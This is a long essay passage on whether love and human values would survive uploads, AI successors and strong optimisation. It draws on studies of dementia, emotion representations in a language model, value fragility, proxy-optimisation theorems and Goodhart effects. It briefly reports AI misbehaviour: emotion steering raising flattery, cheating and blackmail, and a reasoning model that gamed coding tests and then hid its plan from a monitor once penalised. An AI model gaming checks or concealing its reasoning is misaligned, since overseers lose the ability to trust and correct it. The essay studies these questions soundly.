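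### Dementia and the loss of compassion

Some brain diseases weaken a person's concern for others. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), the psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols asked 248 relatives of patients how the illness had changed the patient and whether the patient still seemed to be the same person. The patients had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys control of the muscles; Alzheimer's disease, which usually begins with memory loss; or frontotemporal dementia, which often begins with changes in feeling and behavior.

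Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia were the most likely to feel they were dealing with someone else. Changes in moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, best predicted this feeling, while memory loss had no measurable effect on it. When a patient no longer seemed the same person, the relationship had usually deteriorated too. Strohminger and Nichols had earlier surveyed members of the public online about imaginary cases, including brain transplants. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* explains that these respondents also treated moral traits as more central to identity than other mental capacities.

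*Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a 2026 review, describes changes that relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia may be noticing. These patients have less empathy and are less emotionally involved in moral choices. They often judge accidental harm as if it were intentional, and think an attempt to harm someone is permissible. The reviewers consider this a specific social and emotional deficit rather than a general decline in reasoning. The loss of concern correlates with shrinkage in certain brain areas, including the amygdala.

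The diseases therefore suggest that concern for others depends much more on particular brain systems than on control of the body. This supports the view that an upload could love, if the copy reproduced those systems accurately. An upload who remembered everything but had lost her compassion might seem more of a stranger to her family than one who was forgetful but still kind. People planning such a copy would therefore have good reason to test for kindness as carefully as for memory.

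"She's a different person" may only mean that someone has changed a great deal. *The moral self and moral duties* argues that similarity alone cannot explain people's answers about such cases, though it accepts that its design could not completely separate similarity from identity. Whichever the relatives meant, they were reporting a loss that mattered to them. Their judgments do not settle whether the patient is literally a new person, or how much a life without compassion is worth.

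Many people with frontotemporal dementia do not realise that they have changed. A mother with the disease might become indifferent to her son and see nothing wrong. This is probably the closest existing case to the woman in a future like Bostrom's who edits away her attachment and is glad of it. The comparison is imperfect because the disease also damages judgment and nobody chooses it. Still, it shows that a person can lose concern for others without feeling the loss, and that the people around her may be the first to notice.

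### Affection under antidepressants

Antidepressants change emotion more gently. Many patients who take selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, a common type, say that their good and bad feelings are both muted. Depression can itself deaden feeling, so these reports cannot show how much of this the drug causes. A patient whose depression lifts may also have more affection to give, even if the drug dulls it slightly.

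Sotala worried that people would lose love while seeking relief from unhappiness, and emotional blunting looks like a mild version of that. But patients notice the blunting, and many complain or ask to change their medicine. They still want the feelings the drug has weakened. Sotala's fear would become realistic if a treatment also removed that wish, or if it worked so slowly that nobody remembered what they had felt before.

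### Emotion concepts in a language model

All these people still have human brains that developed in human bodies. A language model, an AI system that learns by predicting text, has never had a body. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of emotion inside one such model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers began with 171 words for emotions. For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They measured the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This left a pattern specific to each emotion, such as fear or love, which they call an emotion vector. After further filtering, they checked whether the same patterns appeared in other text.

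The vectors responded to meaning rather than to particular words. In one test, a user mentioned taking a painkiller for back pain, and the vectors' activity changed when the researchers altered only the dose, from safe to dangerous. In another, the "loving" vector became active just before the model began its reply to each of twelve user messages, which described events ranging from a child's first steps to an eviction. Sofroniew and colleagues take this as a sign that the model tends to respond with empathy.

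The researchers also tested whether the vectors affect behaviour. They had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Then they strengthened one vector while the model considered half of the activities. Strengthening the "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and strengthening the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over another half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time after the first change and about 15% after the second. Other experiments showed that emotion vectors influence how often the model flatters users, cheats on tasks or uses blackmail.

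These results suggest that a system without a body or hormones can produce behaviour organised by something like emotion. The model learned these patterns from human writing, because representing fear or devotion helps it predict what a frightened or devoted character will do next. An AI successor might therefore inherit much of the structure of human affection without anyone designing it. It could inherit hostility in the same way, so learning from human culture would not be enough to make it loving.

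The experiments do not show that the model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues call the patterns "functional emotions" and say these do not imply subjective experience. They also found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the model's activity, although the model can keep track of emotions by drawing on earlier parts of a conversation.

Critics question whether even the word "functional" is justified. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the vectors with emotions in animals and people, which change what an individual attends to, how fast it decides and what it is motivated to do. The vectors alter the model's output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation together. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model may represent fear because a user or a fictional character is afraid. For an emotion to be the model's own, it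 would have to track the model's history and situation, not just reflect what people have written about emotions.

That distinction seems especially important for love. A novelist can understand a devoted mother well enough to predict what she would do, and a swindler can use the same understanding to exploit her, without either of them caring about her son. To show that a model loved someone, researchers would need evidence that it had a stable concern for that person's good, which continued to guide it when the topic changed and when caring brought no reward. Even that evidence would not show whether the model felt anything.

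### How far the evidence reaches

These findings are relevant to the factual assumptions behind the five views, such as whether anyone could remove love without changing the rest of a mind. But the views also disagree about what love is worth, and no experiment on voles or survey of patients can settle that. Someone who thinks love was only a tool and someone who thinks it is a precious accident can both accept all these findings.

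This evidence is most relevant to the view that love needs a human body. People can lose much of their movement and sensation after damage to the spine or brainstem and remain attached to one another. This makes strong versions of that view less likely, but it has no bearing on mortality, and everyone in these studies still had a body. The language model has no body, but researchers cannot yet tell whether it has feelings.

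These cases offer little support for hopes of deepening love. The spinal patients who became more sentimental had suffered a severe injury, and the treated voles acquired an attachment that another species already has. Neither case involves an emotion beyond the present human range. But frontotemporal dementia shows that a person's concern for others can weaken without their intending or noticing it, which makes Sotala's account of gradual loss somewhat more believable.

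The patients' cases have little bearing on fears about competition, because none of the patients was competing with more efficient minds. But the vole research is relevant, because Lim and colleagues suggest that a change in where one gene is active could let pair bonding evolve quickly where selection favours it. If they are right, selection might also remove it quickly, at least in voles.

The spinal and locked-in patients had years to adapt before anyone asked how they felt, and those who adapted worst may have been the least likely to take part. In every human case here, only a few parts of the mind changed, and the rest could compensate, interpret the change and report on it. An upload or a successor might differ in hundreds of ways at once. If one of those changes removed the wish to be close to anyone, the others might make living without that wish feel normal.

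## How much is lost when strong optimisation gets values slightly wrong

A successor could differ from us in hundreds of ways and still share most of our values. Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Value is Fragile* that the future could nonetheless be worth almost nothing if the minds in charge lacked even one of certain human values. Like Soares, he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings, but he thinks almost any minds without a detailed inheritance from human values would build something dull instead.

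### Three omissions

Yudkowsky imagines three minds, each with nearly all human values. The first has no desire for novelty, so it works out the best possible experience and replays it forever. (Whether any intelligent mind would come to dislike repetition is a separate question.) The second wants the feelings that humans most enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. This is Nozick's experience machine on the scale of a civilisation. The third places no value on conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't quite know whether such a mind is possible.

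A hedonist such as Pearce could accept the first two futures if the feelings were good enough, and would object only to the third. So the first two examples support the thesis only for people who already think novelty and contact with reality matter a great deal, such as the mother who would refuse a pill that made her feel her son was thriving.

Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent mind with slightly wrong goals would see no mistake to correct, because it would judge its goals by those same goals.

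He also limits his claim: "Not every single blow will shatter all value". A mind with every human value except the taste for sugar could presumably build a splendid future. His examples make it plausible that some omissions would be terrible, but they give no general way to tell which ones.

### Carlsmith's definition

Carlsmith defined value fragility more precisely in 2024. It is the claim that if two agents' values on reflection differ slightly, and one agent optimises the future very intensely for its own values, we should by default expect that future to be quite low in value by the other's standards. The definition applies to any two agents, so if the claim is true of humans and a slightly misaligned AI, the AI would probably find humanity's ideal future as disappointing as humans would find the AI's.

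Carlsmith separates the fragility of value from the claim that small psychological differences lead to different values after reflection. Two sisters with slightly different temperaments might reach exactly the same values after long thought, and then neither would have anything to fear from the other's ideal future, however fragile value is. They might also end up with slightly different values and still be delighted by each other's ideal futures. They have reason to fear those futures only if reflection leaves a difference between their values and optimisation then magnifies it.

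He doubts that this is true between people. He expects slightly different versions of one person to reach the same values quite often, and he would not be surprised if the futures that various humans would choose on reflection were pretty great by his own standards.

Some values are clearly not fragile. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist would be fully satisfied in a universe that another agent had filled with paperclips, though the second agent would be very dissatisfied with a universe that contained only one. People who care mainly about preventing suffering would also lose little in a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks, since none of these suffer. The thesis that value is fragile therefore holds only for values that can be satisfied only by something specific and rare.

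### Love, play and a hundred units

A small example lets us measure how much value different errors lose. Suppose a civilisation divides 100 units of resources between love, which gets *x* units, and play, which gets *y*, and that the true value of the result is √(*xy*). This formula assumes that each good is worth little without the other, which many people would dispute. The best division is 50 units each, which gives a value of 50.

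Now suppose a powerful agent divides the resources to maximise a proxy, a measure that stands in for true value.

| Proxy | Love | Play | True value | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(*xy*), the true value | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| *x*, which leaves out play | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| *x*^0.6 × *y*^0.4 | 60 | 40 | 49 | 98% |
| 0.51*x* + 0.49*y* | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Leaving out play destroys all the value, as Yudkowsky would expect. The third row also has an error, giving love 0.6 of the weight instead of half, but this reduces the value by only 2%. As play becomes scarce, each remaining unit counts for more in the proxy, so the agent stops taking resources away from play.

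The last proxy includes both goods and weights them almost equally, yet it does as much damage as omitting play altogether. Under its weights, moving a unit from play to love always gains 0.51 and loses 0.49, however little play is left, so the agent moves every unit. A proxy that trades goods off at a constant rate can't reflect how much more valuable play becomes as it runs out.

This proxy's score differs from the true value by at most about 1.2 when love gets between 40 and 60 units, but by 51 when love gets 100. If every society so far had kept love and play in rough balance, nobody could have learned from experience that the proxy was badly wrong.

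Under the curved formula, the weights can be quite wrong before most of the value is lost. If love had 0.9 of the weight, the result would keep 60% of the best value, and at 0.99 it would keep 20%. Suppose a whole society weakened its love in steps of 1%, as the adoptive mother did with her attachment, and then used its resources in the best way according to its new values. With love at half its old weight relative to play, the result would still have about 94% of the best value by the original standard. With love at 5% of its old weight, it would have about 43%. Under these assumptions, most of the loss comes late, so people would have time to notice it if they still cared.

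The formula for true value matters as much as the proxy. If true value were 0.49*x* + 0.51*y*, the proxy in the last row would still put everything into love, but the result would be 49 out of a possible 51, or 96%. On the view that love and play simply add up and matter about equally, little is lost when one completely replaces the other. Disagreements about fragility may therefore be more about whether one good can make up for another than about optimisation.

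### A theorem about incomplete goals

In the example, the agent that left out play reduced it to nothing. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that this holds much more generally. In the paper's model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

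Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of these attributes slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy score, so the robot would not yet have reached a final state.

A left-out attribute at its minimum need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. When both hold, fully optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push true value to or below any chosen level, however low. The first condition is that, for every given value, the possible states with at least that value form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction gives a result that is either impossible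 or undesirable. The second is that at least one left-out attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, the result is the same whichever attributes the designer picks for the proxy and however the robot optimises it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Advertising revenue is easy to measure, but community well-being is extremely hard to measure. In their simulation, optimising any two of the four raised overall value at first, but it later levelled off and fell.

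How far overall value can fall depends on how low each attribute can go. In this example, overall value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best result gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, a robot that maximises the sum of only two will raise each to about 7.1 and leave the others at zero, for a total of about 14. That is a loss of 29%, which is serious but far from the unlimited loss in the theorem.

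In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth raises this as one of two objections to the second theorem. In his example, happiness and beauty both start at 2, for a total of 4. A robot that maximises happiness alone ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero. That is better than the start, though well short of the best total of about 6.6. If both had started at 3, the same robot would have made things worse.

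Neth's second objection is that the compactness condition rules out any measure of value with a lowest possible level. He argues that a proxy can fail badly even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. The example of love and play supports him. Its true value cannot fall below zero, so the second theorem does not cover it, yet two of the proxies destroy everything. Neth prefers to assume that in the best states, at least one attribute the proxy leaves out is above its minimum. Together with the first theorem, this guarantees that an agent that fully optimises the proxy will miss the best outcome, but it does not determine by how much. Concluding from these theorems that the future would be "worth almost nothing" also requires a view about how goods combine.

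### Errors that leave nothing out

A designer who included everything people care about could still go wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. Cross and colleagues prove that if a state is terrible by human standards, but no attribute can rise in it without another falling, some proxy of this kind will lead a powerful optimiser there. One of their examples is an AI system that runs a restaurant, with a proxy that always rises with both the number of meals and the satisfaction of customers. That proxy can still score highest when the kitchen serves as many meals as it can and nobody enjoys them. The straight-line proxy for love and play is another example.

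Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that agree with human values almost everywhere. In a railway example, an AI system sets two switches, which gives four possible outcomes. Humans rate them 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. The system gives the first three the same ratings but rates the crash at 1, so it will cause the crash. They show that in a continuous world such a proxy always exists, however strict the test it has to pass. Adding a tall, thin spike to the true values at the worst possible state produces one. A test that samples states at random will almost never hit the spike, but a strong enough optimiser will find it.

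These results show that fatal proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the spike is artificial, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Some evidence suggests that machine learning favours simple functions, which might make isolated spikes rare. But favouring simple functions would not prevent the straight-line error, because a straight line is simpler than a curve.

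Another small error is to confuse instrumental value with final value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a large reward each time it reaches its goal, but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Another state is useful only as a means to the goal. The proxy reward is correct except that it gives this state a twentieth of the reward for the goal, which the agent can collect at every moment it remains there. If the wait after each success is long enough, remaining in that state earns more on average than pursuing the goal, so the agent stays there permanently.

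People who use contraception also pursue sex, a means of reproduction, while avoiding reproduction itself. Judged by reproduction alone, this is a loss, but most of them don't regret it, so how fragile value is always depends on whose values are used to judge the loss.

### Extreme scores

Goodhart's law is the observation that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In extremal Goodhart, the version most relevant here, a proxy that correlates with true value in ordinary cases may stop doing so at extreme scores, which are the scores a strong optimiser selects for. Whether this happens depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed.

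Suppose that each possible future has a true value, and that its proxy score is this value plus an independent error. Let the value and the error both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of a future's score then comes from its value and half from the error, so a future that scores 4 has an expected value of 2, and one that scores 10 has an expected value of 5. Value rises only half as much as the score, but stronger optimisation keeps producing better futures, so value isn't fragile in this case.

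The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds some number *e* is 1/*e*³. It then exceeds 10 once in a thousand cases. The true value still follows the bell curve, so it exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ cases. If an optimiser finds a future with a score of 10, that score almost certainly comes from a large error, and the future's expected value is only about 0.4. At a score of 100 the expected value is about 0.04, so the result gets closer to an average future as the optimiser searches harder.

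As Carlsmith states the argument, if an extreme score carries no information about true value, we should expect the value of a randomly chosen point in the space of possible worlds. Most people would value a random arrangement of matter at about zero. But if value is heavy-tailed and the error in the score is not, extreme scores almost entirely reflect true value. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that errors have the heavier tail and are independent of value, and nobody has measured either for whole futures.

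### Over-optimisation in language models

Researchers can measure these things in language models. To train a model on human preferences, developers usually ask people to compare pairs of answers. A second system, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments and serves as a proxy for what people want. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI made the classic measurement in 2022. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. They then optimised language models to score well on the proxies. The proxy scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. Larger proxies and more training data improved the results.

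"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" studies one simple method, in which the system generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and fits the judge's score with the formula *d*(*α* − *βd*). Here *d* measures how far optimisation has moved the system from its starting point, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. On this formula, the score peaks when *d* is *α*/(2*β*), exactly halfway to the point where all the gains are lost. The score declines smoothly, which is better than a sudden collapse, but a curve fitted to moderate optimisation is a poor guide to the effects of extreme optimisation.

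Developers commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the original language model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed, weakening this penalty allows true usefulness to rise without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some models can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. The reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may not, because heavy tails are common in the real world. Even the heavy-tailed case is milder than Yudkowsky's examples, since a system no better than the original language model can still be quite useful.

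Later experiments have found models that exploit proxies more deliberately. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a reasoning model that learned, while training on programming tasks, to make the tests pass without solving the problems. This plan often appeared in its written reasoning. The researchers then penalised the model for such reasoning. The penalty was a second proxy, for honesty, and the model learned to avoid it by cheating without mentioning the plan.

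These findings are good evidence that strong optimisation finds the gaps in a proxy, but much weaker evidence that the gaps are fatal. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) take the danger very seriously, but they say most published examples of such behaviour are benign and designers can typically fix the objective. They worry about systems too capable for anyone to correct in time.

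### Whether real errors would be fatal

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, questioned in 2019 whether small errors in an AI system's values would destroy nearly everything. She pointed out that the usual examples leave out some value entirely, which is the kind of mistake people make when they write a description by hand. Someone describing a human face in words might forget the nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces makes different mistakes, and the faces it generates usually look very much like real ones. If AI systems learn human values in the same way, their errors might be more like the wrong weight in the third row of the table than the missing good in the second.

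Her example is persuasive about ordinary faces. Image generators produce convincing ones because they imitate the faces in their training data. But a strong optimiser would search for the most face-like image possible. When researchers run a similar search for the image that most activates part of an image-recognition network, with no other constraint, they tend to get noise and meaningless patterns. So a system can recognise typical cases well and still give its highest score to nonsense.

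John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, replied to Grace that the dispute depends on what counts as a small error. Two descriptions of a good future may seem nearly identical to people but be far apart in the way an AI system represents the world, or the reverse. He thinks nobody yet knows the right way to measure the distance. The table supports his point. If we compare weights, the proxy 0.51*x* + 0.49*y* is only 0.01 away from perfect balance and *x*^0.6 × *y*^0.4 is ten times as far away, but the first is ruinous and the second is nearly harmless.

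If a proxy is never wrong by more than some amount *ε* in any possible state, fully optimising it provably loses at most 2*ε* of true value. At worst, the proxy underrates the best state by *ε* and overrates the state that the agent chooses by *ε*. In the table, *x*^0.6 × *y*^0.4 is never wrong by more than about 7.5, so optimising it could not have lost more than about 15, and it actually lost 1. The spike that Cross and colleagues describe is consistent with this bound, because its error is tiny on average but enormous at one point. A proxy protects people when its worst-case error is small, but ordinary testing mostly measures the average error.

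Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how many bits of information about human preferences an objective must contain to be safe. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second grows as the agent becomes less likely to be able to bring about any particular outcome, because the designer then has to describe many alternatives. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions, which would make the task hopeless.

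That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose the chance of attaining any given outcome is one in a million, the safety threshold is 0.5, and an arbitrary goal would score 0.01, the figure Marklund and colleagues use. Their bound is then about 2.3 million bits, less than a typical photograph. It reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare. The main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Human values don't fit this assumption, since someone who knows that a parent wants one child to be safe can guess that the parent wants the next child to be safe too. Marklund and colleagues also treat a simple case in which the agent can generalise between similar outcomes, and argue that it would still need a prohibitive amount of information, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

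Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, thought that much of the debate about Grace's argument was confused because people were picturing different futures. He argued that fragility measures how much the outcome changes when someone's motives change slightly, which depends on what happens between the motives and the outcome. A small error might be fatal if a single all-powerful agent followed a fixed goal forever, but the same error might do little harm in one of many systems that people could inspect and replace. So two people could agree about how wrong a goal was and still disagree about whether value was fragile.

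Turner also stressed that the thesis is not specific to AI and would apply equally to uploads with altered emotions, or to a world government that fixed its laws for a million years. He accepted Yudkowsky's basic point that somebody or something with values close to ours has to steer the future, because resources arranged for one purpose rarely serve another.

### Satiable values and milder optimisation

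Much of the argument so far assumes that the agent always wants more, which Carlsmith questions. An agent with satiable values can get nearly everything it wants from a small share of the universe. If it wanted a billion paperclips and no more, it could make them and leave the other galaxies to people who love and play. But an agent with many modest desires and one unlimited desire will end up spending most of its resources on the unlimited one. Whether future minds would have an unlimited desire is an open question. Competition might favour it, since agents that always want more would take whatever the satisfied ones left.

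An agent with unlimited desires could still leave room for others if it cared somewhat about how things went by the others' standards. This resembles Soares's wish for everyone to have whatever ice cream they enjoy. Carlsmith thinks a modest amount of such concern could make the thesis false for many pairs of agents. It would help most if the others had satiable values, because someone who values every galaxy equally would still regard a gift of one galaxy in a thousand as a loss of 99.9%.

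He is less sure that dividing power among many agents would help. If value is fragile and each agent's values were slightly wrong, they might fill one region of the universe with paperclips and another with staples. Perhaps agents that had to live with one another would develop something healthier, but he has not found a convincing explanation of how.

Agents might also optimise less hard. A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the best-scoring options instead of taking the very best. If it divided the 100 units using the straight-line proxy and picked from the top tenth of divisions, love would get between 90 and 100 units. The average true value would be about 20, compared with 0 under full optimisation and about 39 if the division were chosen completely at random. With the proxy *x*^0.6 × *y*^0.4, the same quantiliser would average about 49, almost as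 much as the true values would allow. Mild optimisation limits the harm from a bad proxy, but it needs a reasonably good proxy to produce much benefit.

Marklund and colleagues prove a related result that they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a designer can convey, some proxy, optimised with some limited strength, will do better than acting with no information, as long as some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. Beyond a certain point, more capability makes things worse. They compare an untrained robot, which falls over and lies there, with a superintelligent one that pursues an arbitrary goal and might rearrange the world to achieve it. The practical problem is finding the right strength in advance, since the agent's own score doesn't show when true value has started to fall.

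People wouldn't have to find it in advance if they could keep correcting the robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works in their model under somewhat stronger assumptions. At regular intervals, the human checks the state of the world and gives the robot a new proxy made up of the attributes that matter most at that point. If the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between updates, each step is an improvement until the most important attributes matter equally. If the robot can also keep every attribute outside the current proxy constant, a suitable series of proxies leads to the best possible state. In the example of love and play, a human who saw play running short would tell the robot to make more of it.

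Grace had made a similar point about the real world, where she saw a race between how fast people correct AI systems and how fast those systems gain influence. The mathematical result partly supports her optimism, but only if the robot does not interfere with the updates and the human keeps caring about the right things. A society that had gradually edited away its own interest in play, for example, would not see the disappearance of play as something to correct.

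## How narrow the target of a very good future is

A future can fall short of its potential even without a runaway optimiser. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse conclude that even a rich, free and happy civilisation could easily miss most of the value within its reach. They also conclude that people would probably have to aim at a very good future deliberately to get one.

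### A scale made of gambles

MacAskill and Moorhouse use gambles to define what it means for a future to miss "most" of the value. They assign a value of 0 to near-term extinction with no worthwhile successor, and a value of 1 to the best feasible future. Any other future has value *p* if having it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. For example, a world without love has a value of 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction.

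A mostly-great future has a value above 0.5, so it is better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. A near-best future, or eutopia, has a value above 0.9. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so it need not be perfect.

A person can use this scale and still refuse such gambles if she thinks it wrong to stake everybody's life even on the better prospect. But she has to be able to compare any two prospects, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a "very substantive assumption" in a footnote to Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*. The assumption excludes anyone who thinks love and play are too different to weigh against each other.

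### Common-sense utopia

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that harms nobody, and they can choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering the world, nature has recovered, and neither animals nor artificial beings suffer much.

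Most people would surely call this a great future. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi report their own common-sense intuition that no future could be good enough to justify giving up common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of extinction. But this intuition only places common-sense utopia above 0.001. To be mostly great, it has to be better than the same gamble at 50-50 odds, and there are several reasons it might not be.

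An otherwise good future may be far too small. If additional good lives make the world better, a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as a flourishing solar system, though nobody in the solar system would feel they were missing anything. The future may also have the wrong number of people for its resources. The total view in population ethics adds up everyone's wellbeing, so it might favour a vast number of modestly happy lives. A critical-level view counts only wellbeing above some threshold and subtracts any shortfall, so it might count many of those lives as a loss.

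People in the future might own digital minds and treat them much worse than they should. Or they might let digital minds vote, and those minds might multiply until they controlled society and human values disappeared. People might also fill the available space with beings that feel bliss but have no friends, knowledge or room to grow. A hedonist could approve of this, but G. E. Moore, who thought pleasure was not the only good, would have been appalled.

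The description of common-sense utopia does not mention love. All hundred billion people in it could have edited away their attachments and still be wonderfully happy and free. Their contentment would not show that they had lost nothing, because people who can engineer their own and their children's preferences can become satisfied with very little.

These possible flaws cannot all be real. Someone who thinks only happiness matters will regret a civilisation's spending on art and friendship, while someone who values friendship will object if the civilisation spends nothing on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that often no choice is acceptable on every reasonable moral view. This gives people who are unsure about ethics good reason to expect some serious mistake, but it gives less reason to people with settled views, who have to worry only about what they themselves consider flaws.

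### Multiplying and adding

One flaw could do this much damage if the value of a future is the product of several factors. MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy model multiplies *N* factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the average value of a future is 2^(−*N*).

With five factors, the average value is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile has a value of 0.48. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the future at the 99.9th percentile the best feasible future, although their formal definition uses the 99.99th percentile, where the value would be about 0.64.

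The difference matters a little because it determines whether a moral view counts as "fussy". They call a view fussy if, on that view, mostly-great futures are very unlikely, say below 1%, when nobody makes an unusual effort to bring about the best outcome. If the best feasible value is 0.64, about 0.6% of the futures in the model are mostly great, so the view is fussy. If it is 0.48, about 1.6% are mostly great, so the view is just above the threshold and isn't fussy.

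If love is one of the five factors, and a future scores 0.9 on the other four but only 0.1 on love, the product is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.066, which is less than a tenth of the best feasible value. The average of the five scores is 0.74. Raising love to 0.9 would multiply the product by nine, to 0.59, but raise the average only to 0.9.

If the value of a future were the average of its factors, about 62% of futures would be mostly great instead of 0.6%. The factors and their probabilities are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the factors combine.

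MacAskill and Moorhouse offer two analogies for treating the value of a future as a product of many factors. Wealth is distributed roughly as it would be if it were the product of many factors. A person whose life goes well except for chronic pain or severe depression may be much closer in wellbeing to the median person than to the most fortunate. Wealth is a means, so its distribution is weak evidence about final value. The second analogy is better, but it supports a milder conclusion, because a median life is still well worth living.

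People with locked-in syndrome would score close to zero on physical ability, yet most respondents to the French survey rated themselves happy. A very low score in one respect doesn't have to ruin everything else. Love could be an exception if other goods lose their worth without it, but that needs an argument specific to love.

### Which moral views are demanding

MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a more systematic argument that doesn't depend on the toy model. They sort moral views by how value grows with resources and find that most plausible views are fussy.

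On some views, such as the total view, value has no ceiling, and twice the resources, used equally well, would produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on these views an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Filling all the galaxies with pleasant lives would also fall short if the best uses of resources are far better than nearly all others.

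MacAskill and Moorhouse think they probably are. They cite a survey in which more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy that love brings, though they suspect him of hyperbole. (Such extreme highs would also make extremal Goodhart less of a danger.)

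MacAskill sounds more cautious in *Against Maxipok* (2026), where he and Assadi say they "wouldn't bet on" a strong version of this idea. They mention evidence that perceived intensity grows only with the logarithm of a stimulus, and they doubt that human experience reveals much about value on a cosmic scale. The target would be wider if a loving human life produced at least half as much value from its resources as anything else could, because a universe full of such lives would then be mostly great. On a linear view, the future would still have to be enormous, but there would be a good deal of freedom about what to fill it with.

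Other views put a ceiling on value, which can make a very good future easier to reach, because a civilisation close to the ceiling has little left to gain. But if the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, these views behave like linear ones. The universe probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, so humanity can change the total only slightly, and over such a small range value rises almost in proportion to what humanity adds. If the universe is infinite, the total might already be at its ceiling. Nothing humanity did would then change the total, so the view would not be demanding at all.

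If there is a ceiling on the value humanity can contribute, it could be low enough to reach, but whether a very good future is a narrow target then depends on how bad things are counted. Suppose that one star system of common-sense utopia is one unit of good, that *g* units are worth 1 − 2^(−*g*), and that bad things subtract value along the same curve. One unit of good then achieves half of the maximum, and ten achieve nearly all of it. A civilisation might fill all 10²² star systems within reach and spend only one part in 10²² of its resources, or one star system's worth, on bad things. The same share of the world's present wealth, about $400 trillion, would be four millionths of a cent.

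If goods and bads are counted separately, the goods are worth almost exactly 1 and the single unit of bad subtracts 0.5. The whole universe is then worth no more than one happy star system, and a second unit of bad would reduce its value to 0.25. If bads have more weight than goods, an even smaller amount of bad is enough to cause the same loss.

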